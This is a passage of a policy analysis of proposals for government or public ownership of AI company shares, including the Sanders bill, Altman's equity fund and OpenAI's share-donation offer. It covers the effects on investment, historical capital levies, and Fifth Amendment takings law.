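A yearly share issue can also be based on a company's value, whether or not it makes a profit. Saez and Zucman (2021), in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations’ Stock*, proposed that companies based in the G20 countries pay a yearly tax of 0.2 percent of the value of their stock. The tax would apply to listed companies and to private ones worth more than $1 billion. With stock markets worth slightly more than $90 trillion, it would raise about $180 billion a year. It would cover companies such as Amazon and Tesla, which became very valuable before they made large profits.

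A company could pay in cash or in new shares. However, Saez and Zucman expected the tax authority to resell any shares it received, so the public would end up with money and other investors with the shares. If a government kept them all, it would own 2 percent of each company after ten years and about 18 percent after a century. At a rate of 1 percent, it would own 63 percent after a century. (Their paper says 73 percent, apparently a slip, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.)

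Whoever owned the shares when the law passed would bear most of the cost. Saez and Zucman give the example of investors who discount future payments at 4 percent a year. A permanent tax of 0.2 percent would then immediately cut the share price by 0.2/4, or 5 percent. People who bought shares later would pay the lower price and so earn a normal return.

Sam Altman (2021) proposed a much higher rate than this for an American Equity Fund, which would tax all companies above a certain value, whether or not they worked on AI. Each year, these companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal part of the proceeds in dollars and shares, which Altman estimated at $13,500 a year after a decade.

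Altman reached that estimate by valuing US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assuming that both would double in ten years, and subtracting 15 percent for the effect of the tax. This leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5 percent of that is $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. About $8,500 of it would come as shares. Those shares would be ownership transferred from existing shareholders, not income that the companies had earned for the fund. If people sold their shares to pay the rent, the public would lose its stake as quickly as it gained it.

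Altman admitted that companies might respond by staying private, moving abroad or paying cash to shareholders instead of investing it. He suggested letting the tax on large private companies accumulate until they went public, and basing liability partly on revenue earned in America. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. The rate had to stay well below the companies' average growth rate. If a company's value grows by 7 percent a year while it issues 2.5 percent more shares, each existing share still gains about 4.4 percent.

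Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, has a more basic objection to yearly share issues. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, he finds it strange to collect shares in years without profits and warns that doing so "could completely dilute the private shareholders". Their fraction would never reach zero, but at Altman's rate it would fall to half in 28 years. This dilution matters less in Altman's plan than it would with a single public fund, because the new owners would be millions of individuals.

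Two plans for employee ownership avoided the problem by capping the employees' stake. In 2018, Britain's Labour Party proposed "inclusive ownership funds" for companies with more than 250 employees. Each company would have transferred 1 percent of its shares a year, up to 10 percent, to a fund that its workers managed together. A worker could receive at most £500 a year in dividends, and the rest would have gone to the government. Sanders proposed a similar plan in 2019, while running for president. Large companies would have issued shares to an employee fund at a rate of 2 percent a year until it owned 20 percent. Westerberg notes that the employees would have elected the fund's trustees and received the dividends. Labour lost the 2019 election and Sanders lost the nomination, so neither plan became law.

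Employee funds suit AI companies badly because these companies are worth a great deal and employ few people. If a company worth $850 billion had 5,000 employees, a 20 percent fund would hold $34 million for each of them. A bank clerk who lost her job to the company's software would get nothing. Meidner had seen the same difficulty with profit-sharing inside a single company, which is why he wanted collective funds. Labour's £500 limit would help, because at a very valuable company nearly all of the dividends would go to the government and the employees would mainly gain votes.

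### Ownership without control

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, would replace the corporate income tax with shares. In *Trump Has the Grain of a Good Idea with His Intel Extortion*, he says that companies pay less than 17 percent of their profits in tax, although the rate is 21 percent. They can do this because profit is hard to define and they pay experts to make it look small. Baker would give the government non-voting shares equal to 21 percent of each company's stock, so that it received whatever the other shareholders received.

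For example, the government might own 21 percent of a company worth $400 billion. If the company paid a dividend of $10 billion, the government would get $2.1 billion. If it spent $20 billion to buy back a twentieth of everyone's shares, the government would get $4.2 billion and still own 21 percent. If someone bought the whole company for $400 billion, the government would get $84 billion. Managers could reduce these payments only by cheating all their shareholders.

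A company that already pays the full 21 percent would lose little from this exchange, while one that avoids the tax would lose more. Baker's plan would therefore cost companies much less than the Sanders bill, which would take the shares in addition to the income tax. In an earlier version, Baker (2017) suggested requiring the shares only from listed companies and letting private companies choose between shares and a higher tax rate.

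The drawback is that the income tax applies to profits when a company earns them, while a shareholder usually has to sell shares or wait for the company to pay something out. Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so a government that needed revenue would have to sell its shares and would eventually run out. In this respect, Baker's exchange would be worse for the budget than an extra equity tax, because the Treasury would also give up the income tax.

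After Trump ordered a plan for a national fund, Bankman and Gergen (2025) made the same proposal in *How Trump’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Could Solve a Tax Problem*, except that they would put the non-voting shares in that fund. Most American oil is privately owned, so the federal government lacks the oil revenue that countries such as Norway have put into their funds.

Baker opposes Sanders's AI fund, though he might seem to be a natural ally. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that Trump's conduct shows why the federal government should not help to run private businesses. This fits his preference for shares without votes. Common Dreams (2026) also quotes his warning that AI is probably "in a massive bubble" and that the fund would end up channeling money to the industry's billionaires. The bubble argument is weaker, because the government would have paid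 nothing for its shares. It would become a serious objection if the government started spending money to keep share prices up.

James Meade, a British economist who shared the Nobel prize in 1977, wanted the state to own much more than Baker wants it to, with just as little control. In *Agathotopia* (1989), he proposed that the state should gradually acquire about half of the country's productive capital, leave management to others and pay the income to citizens as a "social dividend". Meade called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation" because it reversed what Britain had done after the Second World War. The government then took control of companies but compensated their owners with bonds, and the interest used up much of what the companies earned.

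Sanders and Meade both proposed one half, but Meade meant half of the whole economy, so his fund would also share in the gains of banks and other users of AI. Meade relied on taxes and budget surpluses over many years to pay for the shares, which would be difficult for the US government because it runs a deficit.

The compulsory plans would transfer very different amounts over ten years, assuming that companies under Meidner's plan earn 10 percent of their value each year and that all rates apply in full from the start.

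| Plan | Shares transferred after 10 years | Limit | Who ends up with the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | 50%, apart from penalties and buybacks | A public fund |
| Meidner | 18% | None | Union-controlled funds |
| Saez and Zucman | 2% | None | Investors who buy them from the government |
| Altman, 2021 | 22% | None | Individual citizens |
| Labour, 2018 | 10% | 10% | Employee funds |
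| Sanders, 2019 | About 20% | 20% | Employee funds |
| Baker | 21% | 21% | The government, without votes |

### OpenAI's offer to give shares away

In April 2026, OpenAI published its proposal for a Public Wealth Fund. The fund could pay citizens directly, "regardless of their starting wealth or access to capital" (quoted in Nolan). Companies would donate the fund's first shares, so Congress would not have to appropriate any money. In early July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting a 5 percent stake from each of the leading AI companies.

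OpenAI's gift would dilute its existing shareholders. At the June valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent is worth about $42 billion, or $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, as in the Sanders bill, each person would get about $6 a year from OpenAI's shares. That sum would grow if the company did. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, but that is still less than $200 per person.

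The offer is also smaller than Altman's 2021 plan. That plan's tax of 2.5 percent a year would transfer nearly 5 percent of a company in two years and then continue. The plan was compulsory and covered large companies in every industry.

Besides national funds, Anthropic has suggested giving people capital of their own. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, Anthropic argued in a recent paper for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts". "Pre-distributive" means that people would own assets from the start and share in the gains as they arose, so the government would not have to tax the winners afterwards. People whose jobs are exposed to AI would have priority. This would direct the money to those who most need the insurance, though someone would have to decide which jobs count as exposed. Individuals would own the shares in these accounts, whereas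 a national fund would hold them in one block with many votes.

OpenAI has discussed a similar arrangement. Axios reports that donated shares could go into Trump accounts, the government's investment accounts for Americans under 18. The company has not settled on a design, and accounts that exclude adults would be a poor fit for its idea of a fund for all citizens.

The main objection to a donation is that it may buy favors. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call voluntary deals a form of corruption in which AI companies bribe Trump to hold off regulation. They expect any donated stake to come without votes and to be easy for a later administration to undo. The suspicion is reasonable. When the 5 percent offer became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Directors who give away $42 billion of their shareholders' company would also normally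 have to explain what the company gets in return.

OpenAI could also gain customers. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby argued that Altman wants to show investors that the government is on his side before OpenAI sells shares to the public. He pointed to the Intel deal, after which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked other technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to consider Intel when they needed chips. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win over the administration.

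None of this proves that there was a bargain. Altman's talks with officials began well before Sanders announced his plan (Fortune, 2026), so he did not invent the idea to head off a 50 percent tax. His suggestion that all the leading companies give the same fraction would reduce the risk that the government would favor OpenAI over its rivals, but not the risk that it would go easy on all of them because it owned part of each.

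Sending the shares somewhere other than the government would weaken the objection, because officials would have less reason to protect the companies if the Treasury owned nothing. *Citizen Capitalism* proposes a "Universal Fund" that companies and wealthy individuals would fill with gifts. Any American citizen aged 18 or older could register as a shareholder for free. A president could still be grateful to a company for a gift to voters. The plan's weakness is that it depends on generosity, and a company that gave shares when its rivals did not would dilute only its own investors.

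David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until shortly before the June talks, has cautioned against government stakes, partly because of what a Democratic administration might do with them. Trump said in June that he would soon meet technology companies to discuss a partnership. In early July, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations about OpenAI's offer were very preliminary, and no agreement appears to have followed by December 2026. Even if OpenAI and Trump agreed on a gift of shares, the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold them, unless it could place them in an existing or new body connected to the government.

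## What a public stake does to investment

If OpenAI gave the public 5 percent of its shares, its directors would presumably check first that they could still raise the money they need. The Sanders bill would take half of the company whether or not they agreed. Investors who have already paid for data centers and models could not take their money back, but those whom AI companies ask for money next year could invest it elsewhere.

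### Money already spent

Suppose a company has spent $1 billion on a data center that earns $150 million a year after running costs. If the government takes half of the company, the private owners' part of those earnings falls to $75 million. They will still keep the data center open, since closing it would earn them nothing.

A capital levy, a one-time tax on existing wealth, relies on the same logic. As O'Donovan explains in *One-off wealth taxes* (2021), owners cannot shrink their bill by saving less or moving away, because it depends on what they owned on a date that has already passed. A yearly wealth tax gives them a reason to do both every year. A government can therefore set a levy at a much higher rate than a yearly tax, as long as nobody expects the levy beforehand and everyone believes it will not be repeated.

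After a government has taken a stake once, investors have good reason to doubt that it will never do so again. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $130 million, and investors think there is a probability q that the government will later take half of it. To them the project is worth 130 × (1 − q/2) million dollars, which is less than it costs if q is above 46 percent. If the project is worth only $110 million, the threshold falls to 18 percent.

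A promise not to repeat the levy may not reassure investors. The government wants companies to expect no levy before they build, but once they have built, a levy raises money and doesn't seem to deter any investment, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Investors can foresee this and invest less. Economists call this the time-consistency problem. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott won the 2004 economics prize partly for their work on it, described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). UC Davis' *Dynamic inconsistency* notes that the problem arises even when policymakers want the same things as citizens, because policymakers' options change once other people have acted.

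The tax in the Sanders bill would take effect 90 days after enactment, which would give companies advance notice and time to move money out of the fund's reach. The bill as introduced counts shares that a company has bought back, but it has no similar rule for dividends. A company worth $1,000 could borrow $300 and pay it to its owners before the tax took effect. The owners would then end up with $650 ($300 in cash and half of a company now worth $700) instead of $500.

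The government would also find it hard to present the tax as a unique event. O'Donovan argues that people believed governments would not repeat the levies that followed the world wars because those levies were clearly tied to paying for a war. Sanders's main justification is that companies train their models on other people's work, which they continue to do. But the government would have less to gain from a second levy once it owned half of each company. Investors might even feel safer afterwards if they thought the fund had made other tax increases unnecessary.

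### The record of earlier levies

The levies after the First World War mostly went badly. In Germany and Austria, owners moved a lot of capital abroad. Hungarian landowners and farmers forced a quick repeal, and Czechoslovakia collected only about half of what it had expected. In 1989 the economist Barry Eichengreen reviewed this record and concluded that a levy could succeed only in a case like Japan after 1945, where an occupying power imposed it. The International Monetary Fund relied on his survey when it considered levies in 2013.

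O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen examined only one case after 1945, Japan, and that most European levies of that period worked much better. France's 1945 levy is the closest precedent for an equity tax. According to Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, listed French companies with more than 5 million francs of share capital owed 5 percent, which they could pay in shares or government bonds. They paid 15.4 billion francs, about half of it in shares, and the government set up an investment company to manage its new holdings. Belgium had introduced a 5 percent levy shortly before and seems to have required companies to pay in shares.

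People who studied the French levy at the time saw no wave of asset sales and no sizeable effect on saving, share prices or production. This is mildly encouraging for a 5 percent stake like the one OpenAI has suggested. But France was rebuilding, with inflation of around 50 percent a year, so a moderate fall in investment would have been hard to notice.

West Germany's 1952 levy had a 50 percent rate, the same as in the Sanders bill, and the economy grew quickly in the following years. But the government based the tax on what people had owned in June 1948 and let them pay in quarterly instalments until 1979. An owner who doubled the size of a factory after 1948 owed nothing extra, whereas the Sanders fund would own half of everything a company went on to build.

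The governments that imposed the levies after 1945 also had advantages that an American government would lack. Brassac cites an earlier survey that credits the levies' success partly to controls on moving money abroad and to currency reforms. France had controlled foreign exchange since 1939, and it made people exchange their banknotes during the same days in June 1945 when it valued their wealth. Americans today can freely send money abroad.

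Italy, Finland and Switzerland did impose a second levy, each because of a war or the threat of one. In 1947, France raised its levy by a quarter, an increase that taxpayers mocked as the "fifth quarter". After the 2008 financial crisis, Iceland and Ireland extended temporary taxes on wealth, but both dropped them soon afterwards because of public opposition. Investors could reasonably expect a government to extend or increase the "one-time" Sanders tax, although a full repeat in peacetime would be unusual.

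### Why a new project might have to be worth twice its cost

Even if everyone believed there would be no second levy, the bill would affect new investment, because the Treasury would get a free matching share for every share a company issued later.

Suppose an AI company is worth V, and the fund already owns half of it. The private owners' half is worth V/2. The company is considering a project that costs K and is worth Y, where Y is today's value of all the money that the project will bring in. (Other taxes are left out.)

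If the company pays for the project with outside equity, new investors will hand over K only in return for shares worth K. The matching rule ensures that the fund still owns half of the company, which is now worth V + Y. The existing private owners have the rest:

(V + Y) − (V + Y)/2 − K = V/2 + Y/2 − K

They started with V/2, so they gain only if Y/2 is larger than K. The project must be worth more than 2K.

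If the company uses profits it has kept, it exchanges K in cash for a project worth Y. It is then worth V − K + Y, and the private owners have half of that:

V/2 + (Y − K)/2

They gain whenever Y is larger than K. The result is the same if the company borrows, because it then owes K to its lenders.

Under both methods the fund gets half of what the project brings in. But if the company uses profits or debt, the fund also bears half of the cost, whereas with new shares the private owners bear all of it. For a project that costs 100, the existing private owners gain or lose the following amounts:

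| Value of the project | Paid for with new shares | Paid for with profits or debt |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | −40 | +10 |
| 150 | −25 | +25 |
| 200 | 0 | +50 |
| 250 | +25 | +75 |

A project that costs 100 and is worth 150 creates 50 of new wealth. If the company sells shares to pay for it, the fund gains 75 and the existing owners lose 25. The owners would rather not go ahead, but the fund would want the share sale, so the two have a reason to disagree over how to raise money.

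A higher share price would not lower the hurdle, since V drops out of the condition. A highly valued company can raise 100 by selling fewer shares, but each share it must give the Treasury is worth more.

The yearly return a project paid for with new shares would need depends on how long the project takes. Suppose investors normally want 10 percent a year. To be worth 2K, the project would have to earn about 26 percent a year if the whole payoff arrives after five years, or about 18 percent if it arrives after ten.

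The matching rule causes this problem, and a public stake does not need such a rule. If the fund kept its original shares and let later sales dilute it like any other shareholder, the existing owners would gain whenever Y was larger than K. A smaller stake would also do less harm. If the fund insisted on keeping a fraction s without paying, a project would have to be worth K/(1 − s), so one that costs 100 would have to be worth about 105 with a 5 percent stake and 125 with a 20 percent stake.

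### Borrowing, staff pay and start-ups

AI companies would therefore try to pay for projects out of profits and loans. Nvidia and Microsoft could do this easily, but the companies that train the models would struggle. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI projections of losses of $14 billion in 2026 and $44 billion in total between 2023 and 2029. Elon Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was on pace in June for its first profitable quarter. The rule would favor established companies over challengers that still need investors' money.

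More borrowing would make the industry more fragile. A company must pay interest whether or not its new model sells, and AI chips are poor security for a long loan because they quickly become obsolete. If a company borrowed too much and failed, the fund would lose its half, and the bill forbids the fund to spend money to prevent a firm's failure. Loans that lenders can later exchange for shares would only delay the issue of matching shares, which the company would apparently owe when the exchange took place.

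Takeovers would also become harder, because a company that bought a start-up with its own new shares would need the start-up to be worth twice what it paid.

The rule would also discourage companies from paying their staff in shares. If a company worth $1,000 pays its engineers $100 in cash, its value falls to $900 and the private owners' half falls from $500 to $450. If it pays them with new shares worth $100, the fund still has $500, the engineers have $100 and the other private owners have $400, so those owners lose twice as much. The company could instead offer cash bonuses that rise with the share price, but young companies often pay in shares because they are short of cash.

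A start-up approaching the threshold of $200 million in AI receipts would have an incentive to limit its sales. If it is worth $4 billion and has sold $199 million of AI services by December, another $2 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion. It would do better to turn customers away until January. In the longer run, it could stay small or sell itself to a company that already pays the tax.

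Before the tax applies, even investing retained profits is risky. The owners of an untaxed start-up can pay themselves its spare cash and keep all of it. If they invest the cash and the company then crosses the threshold, they will own only half of the result, so the project again has to be worth 2K. If the company borrows the money instead and still owes it when the tax applies, the project has to be worth only K, because the fund bears half of the debt.

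Most start-ups fail, so their investors depend on the few large successes that the bill would tax. Suppose a $10 million investment has a one in ten chance of growing to $150 million and is otherwise worthless, making it worth $15 million on average. If the tax takes half of the successful company, the average falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the amount invested, and a careful investor would refuse. The threshold exempts small companies from the tax but does little to protect the returns investors expect when deciding whether to finance them.

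### When the state pays its share of the costs

A government can take a large share of an industry's profits without discouraging investment if it also pays the same share of the costs. The American economist E. Cary Brown set out this idea in 1948. Under what is now called the Brown tax, the government takes a fraction t of a company's receipts and pays the company the same fraction of its spending, in the year the company spends it. For a project that costs K and is worth Y, the owners pay (1 − t)K and receive (1 − t)Y, so they come out ahead whenever Y is larger than K, at any tax rate below 100 percent.

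Under Brown's tax at a rate of 50 percent, a project that costs 100 and is worth 150 costs the owners 50 and brings them 75, a gain of 25. The owners gain the same amount under the Sanders bill if the company pays for the project from its profits, because the fund then shares the cost as Brown's tax does. If the company sells new shares to pay for it, the fund does not contribute.

Norway applies something close to Brown's idea to its oil and gas fields in two ways. First, the state has directly owned part of many fields since 1985, separately from its sovereign wealth fund. It pays its fraction of the costs of exploring, building and running each field, and receives the same fraction of the income. The state directly owns about 17 percent of the Johan Sverdrup field, which opened in 2019, so it paid about 17 percent of the construction costs. In 2024, its direct stakes in all fields brought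 in about 220 billion kroner (roughly $20 billion) after costs.

Oil companies also pay 78 percent tax on their own share of the profits. The ordinary company tax accounts for 22 points and a special petroleum tax for the other 56. Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct their investments immediately when calculating the special tax, and the state pays them the tax value of any losses. The ordinary tax still spreads the deduction over several years, so the system does not fully match Brown's tax.

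Companies keep investing under these terms, and spent more than 200 billion kroner (about $19 billion) on Norwegian oil and gas in 2024. Temporary tax relief that parliament granted in 2020 and high gas prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain some of this, but the combined rate has been 78 percent since 1992, through good and bad years. Norway also has an advantage that the United States would lack with AI, because an oil company cannot move an oil field to another country.

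The Sanders fund could copy Norway by paying for its matching shares. To raise $40 billion, a lab would sell $20 billion of shares to private investors and $20 billion to the fund, and existing owners would gain from any project worth more than its cost. But the fund would need large sums, which would have to come from taxpayers, borrowing or the payments Sanders wants to make to households. A fund can do any two of the following but not all three: keep its half for good, avoid paying for new shares, and leave companies free to raise money on normal terms.

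### Whether AI profits can absorb the tax

Supporters of taxing AI can answer that its profits are largely what economists call rents, meaning income beyond what is needed to make an investment worthwhile. A lab that can turn $100 into $300 would still invest even if it needed to get back at least $200, and the tax would take only part of the surplus.

This works better for the most successful models than for the next data center. A company starts with its best projects and moves down the list, while its rivals bid up the price of chips and engineers. The average project may be worth three times its cost while the last one is worth only slightly more than it costs. If the company needed new shares to pay for its projects, the matching rule would stop every project worth between one and two times its cost. Neither side in the dispute over the bill has estimated how many AI projects fall in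 that range.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the owner of an AI model collects a rent equal to 25 percent of the value that AI and the workers around it add. Without this rent, competition would eventually push the net return to zero, leaving no lasting surplus to tax. That is a reason to tax rents, and an equity tax would reach them wherever a company booked its profits. But the 25 percent is an illustrative assumption, and even if it is right, it may be too little to clear the hurdle. If the other 75 percent only repaid the company's investment, a project would be worth 1.33 times its cost.

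Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue instead that investors want AI shares badly enough to accept the tax. They call any forecast about investment speculative, offer no data for their view that demand is "likely robust enough", and concede that dilution would reduce investment. Strong demand does make the one-time tax they proposed easier to bear. Strong demand helps less with the bill's matching rule, because a high share price does not change the hurdle. It would help there only to the extent that investors are right to expect exceptional returns from new projects.

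Recent economics papers give some support for taxing AI, though mostly for reasons other than the bill's. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites earlier work which found that taxes on capital should become more important relative to taxes on wages as more income comes from capital. The paper also separates computers and robots from AI software, whereas the bill would tax the makers of all three the same way. In the paper's model, a tax on capital reduces inequality in the short run if the government distributes the money equally to everyone, but increases inequality if the government uses it to subsidize AI.

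*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) reaches a narrower result. In its model, a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people who do mental work start considering manual jobs, which could happen soon, according to the paper. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists options that the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have considered, including taxes on consumption, rents, computing power and AI services, as well as sovereign wealth funds. A government convinced by these arguments could tax AI heavily and still let a loss-making lab sell shares on the same terms as any other company.

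### Relocation, China and lost innovation

The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, warns that the Sanders bill may reduce investment, drive activity elsewhere and slow innovation, but it does not estimate the size of these effects. Existing shareholders could not avoid the tax by moving abroad, because the company pays it, and the bill would still tax many companies that tried to leave. Founders of new companies, however, could start abroad, and investors could put new money into medicine or energy without leaving the country.

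Much of the evidence on moving concerns taxes on people. California recently voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. Supporters filed the measure 77 days before that date. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* counts at least six billionaires who publicly left during those 77 days, including Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and calculates that close to 30 percent of the taxable wealth left with them. Supporters replied that 77 days was too short to change legal residence, so the state could still have taxed the billionaires who left.

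These departures are good evidence that very rich people react to a levy before it takes effect, but weaker evidence about companies, since Page and Brin can move house without moving Google's engineers. Most people stay when the tax is smaller. Hoover's earlier research found that almost 1 percent of the affected households left California in the year after the state raised its top income taxes in 2012. The state had called that increase temporary but extended it in 2016.

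California voters rejected Proposition 40, a wealth tax on billionaires, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent in November 2026 (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The union behind it had already said it planned to try again in 2028. But voters also passed a measure that will make such a tax much harder to enact (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). A legal limit of this kind is one way to make a promise of "never again" believable. Altman proposed a constitutional limit on the rate in his 2021 plan, but the Sanders bill contains no limit on future levies.

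When David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea of public ownership in June, he mainly feared that it would make America more like China. He wrote that beating China would be no victory if the United States ended up with a "CCP-style social credit system". A separate, economic worry is that American labs would drop projects that Chinese labs could still afford. The matching rule makes this plausible for labs that depend on selling shares, because their Chinese competitors would not face it.

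Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models matched American ones in early 2025 with fewer chips, as a sign that a larger role for government need not hold back technology. The example is weak because, as they acknowledge, the full relationship between DeepSeek and the Chinese government is unknown. It offers little evidence about the effects of a government taking half of a company and half of every later share issue.

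The American Action Forum expects innovation to suffer because political connections would start to matter more than good products. For example, suppliers might win contracts with AI companies through their relationship with the White House. This fear is reasonable for any large public owner, but the Forum gives only arguments for it, no empirical evidence. Some of the danger would depend on how the fund used its votes, especially since its directors could put public goals above profit.

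Hoover makes a better economic argument, which is that AI research benefits many businesses besides the company that pays for it. A project that costs 100 and is worth 150 to its owners might be worth 250 to the whole economy. If the matching rule stopped it, the public would lose much more than the owners would.

Projects can also do harm that their owners do not pay for. For people who, like Sanders, want to be able to slow AI down, some lost investment is a benefit. But the matching rule is a poor way to slow it down, because it would make a loss-making lab's safety research as hard to finance as its next model, while a profitable company could keep building with its own money.

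## Whether a compulsory transfer of shares is lawful

Companies that stood to lose half of their shares would probably sue, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they or their shareholders may challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. Congress can tax people without paying them, but under the Fifth Amendment the government may take private property only if it pays "just compensation". The government would therefore owe nothing for the shares if the transfer is a tax, but roughly what they are worth, $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate, if it is a taking. No American court appears to have ruled on a tax that a company can pay only in its own shares, so both sides would have to argue by analogy from other cases.

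### A tax or a taking

*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published before Sanders released the bill's text, compares the plan to seizing half of someone's house. It relies on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a New York law was a taking because it made landlords let a cable television company attach cables and boxes to their buildings, even though the equipment occupied very little space. According to the post, calling the transfer a tax should make no difference, because otherwise the government could seize a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

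The size of the tax probably does not make it a taking. In *A. Magnano Co. v. Hamilton* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld a tax of 15 cents a pound on margarine, although the seller complained that it would destroy its business. The federal estate tax takes up to 40 percent of an estate's value above an exemption.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose article inspired the bill, quote three signs of a taking from the legal scholar Ari Glogower: the government singles out a particular owner, wants a particular piece of property, or has a particular use for it in mind. The bill mostly avoids the first sign, because its threshold of $200 million in AI receipts is a general rule, even if few companies meet it. It also mostly avoids the third, because the money is for everyone in the United States. But the second counts against the bill, because the Treasury would accept only shares in the company that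 owed the tax.

Sanders's wish for control makes the transfer harder to defend legally. Courts have long allowed taxes meant to change behavior, such as taxes on gun dealers. Those taxes make an activity more expensive, whereas this one would give the government votes and board seats. The Volokh Conspiracy treats control over the use of property as central to owning it, and therefore sees the transfer as expropriation. This objection would be much weaker against the non-voting shares Dean Baker proposed.

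### Oyster shells and raisins

Supporters of the bill rely on *Leonard and Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law requiring oyster packers to give the state 10 percent of their empty shells or the equivalent in money. The state put the shells back in Chesapeake Bay, where young oysters could grow on them. The Court reasoned that Maryland could have taxed the packers 10 percent of the shells' value in cash, so it could ask for the shells themselves, which were "ordinary articles of commerce". Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that shares are also ordinary articles of commerce.

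The test they consider hardest to pass is fungibility, which means that any unit is as good as another, as with dollars but not houses. Publicly traded shares come close to cash, since an owner can sell them within seconds at a known price. Shares in an unlisted company are less like cash, and a block of half the votes is also valuable for the power it gives over the company, which a single share does not provide.

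A later case about raisins is a bigger threat to the bill. To keep prices up, a program dating from the 1930s let a raisin industry committee, backed by the Department of Agriculture, make growers set aside part of their crop for the government without payment. The committee demanded 47 percent of the crop in 2002–03 and 30 percent the next year. Growers had a right to any money left after the government sold these raisins and deducted costs, but nothing was left in the second year. Marvin and Laura Horne, California growers, refused to hand over their raisins. The government fined them about $480,000, the value of the raisins, plus a penalty of about $200,000.

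In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the program was a taking. The government could have limited how many raisins the Hornes sold, which might have cost them just as much, but it could not take the raisins without paying. The Court also rejected the argument that the Hornes had accepted the program by choosing to sell raisins.

In *Horne*, the Court distinguished the oyster case because the raisins belonged to the growers, while wild oysters belonged to the state of Maryland. The packers also had not disputed the state's power to charge for the privilege of using the oysters. In their essay defending the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the oyster case but do not discuss *Horne*.

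Shares in an AI company seem more like raisins than like wild oysters. Sanders might reply that the companies, like the packers, built their business on something public, and the text introduced in the U.S. Senate contains a finding that AI is "a public resource". But Maryland owned its oysters under state law, while the federal government does not own the books and code that AI companies used. Much of that work belongs to authors, who have their own claims for copyright infringement.

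The government's better reply is that *Horne* was not about a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that taxpayers already settle some tax debts with property, and that Massachusetts towns let older residents work off part of their property tax. In most such arrangements, however, the taxpayer owes a sum of money and pays it in another form. Under the Sanders bill, nobody would calculate a dollar amount. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call this the largest constitutional question about their proposal.

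*Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023) shows why it matters that a tax debt has a dollar amount. Geraldine Tyler owed about $15,000 in property tax, interest and penalties on her apartment in Minneapolis. The county sold the apartment for $40,000 and kept all the proceeds. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a government may seize property to collect a tax but may not keep more than the taxpayer owes. If a company owes "half of its shares", a court has no dollar amount to compare with the value of what the Treasury took.

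Congress could reduce this risk by setting the tax in dollars and letting each company choose between paying in cash and paying in shares. France offered a similar choice between shares and government bonds in 1945. But the Treasury would then have to value every company, which the bill is designed to avoid. The richest companies might also pay in cash instead of handing over voting shares.

### New shares and the AIG case

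Bearer-Friend and Polcz also defend the transfer by arguing that the company would issue new shares, so no shareholder would have to give any up. Existing shares would only lose value, and governments do not usually compensate people for that. For instance, a ban on a product can ruin the value of shares in the company that makes it.

An owner of 10 percent of a company would be left with 5 percent whether the government seized half of everyone's shares or received as many new shares as already existed. Since the shareholder's loss would be the same, it would be odd to require compensation for seizure but not for dilution.

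However, issuing new shares affects who can sue, as a dispute over the insurer AIG showed. In September 2008, when AIG was close to bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it up to $85 billion. In return, AIG issued new preferred stock that gave the government a 79.9 percent stake. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder led by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars.

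In *Starr International v. United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for Starr, finding that the Federal Reserve could lend to AIG but could not demand ownership of it. He still awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless.

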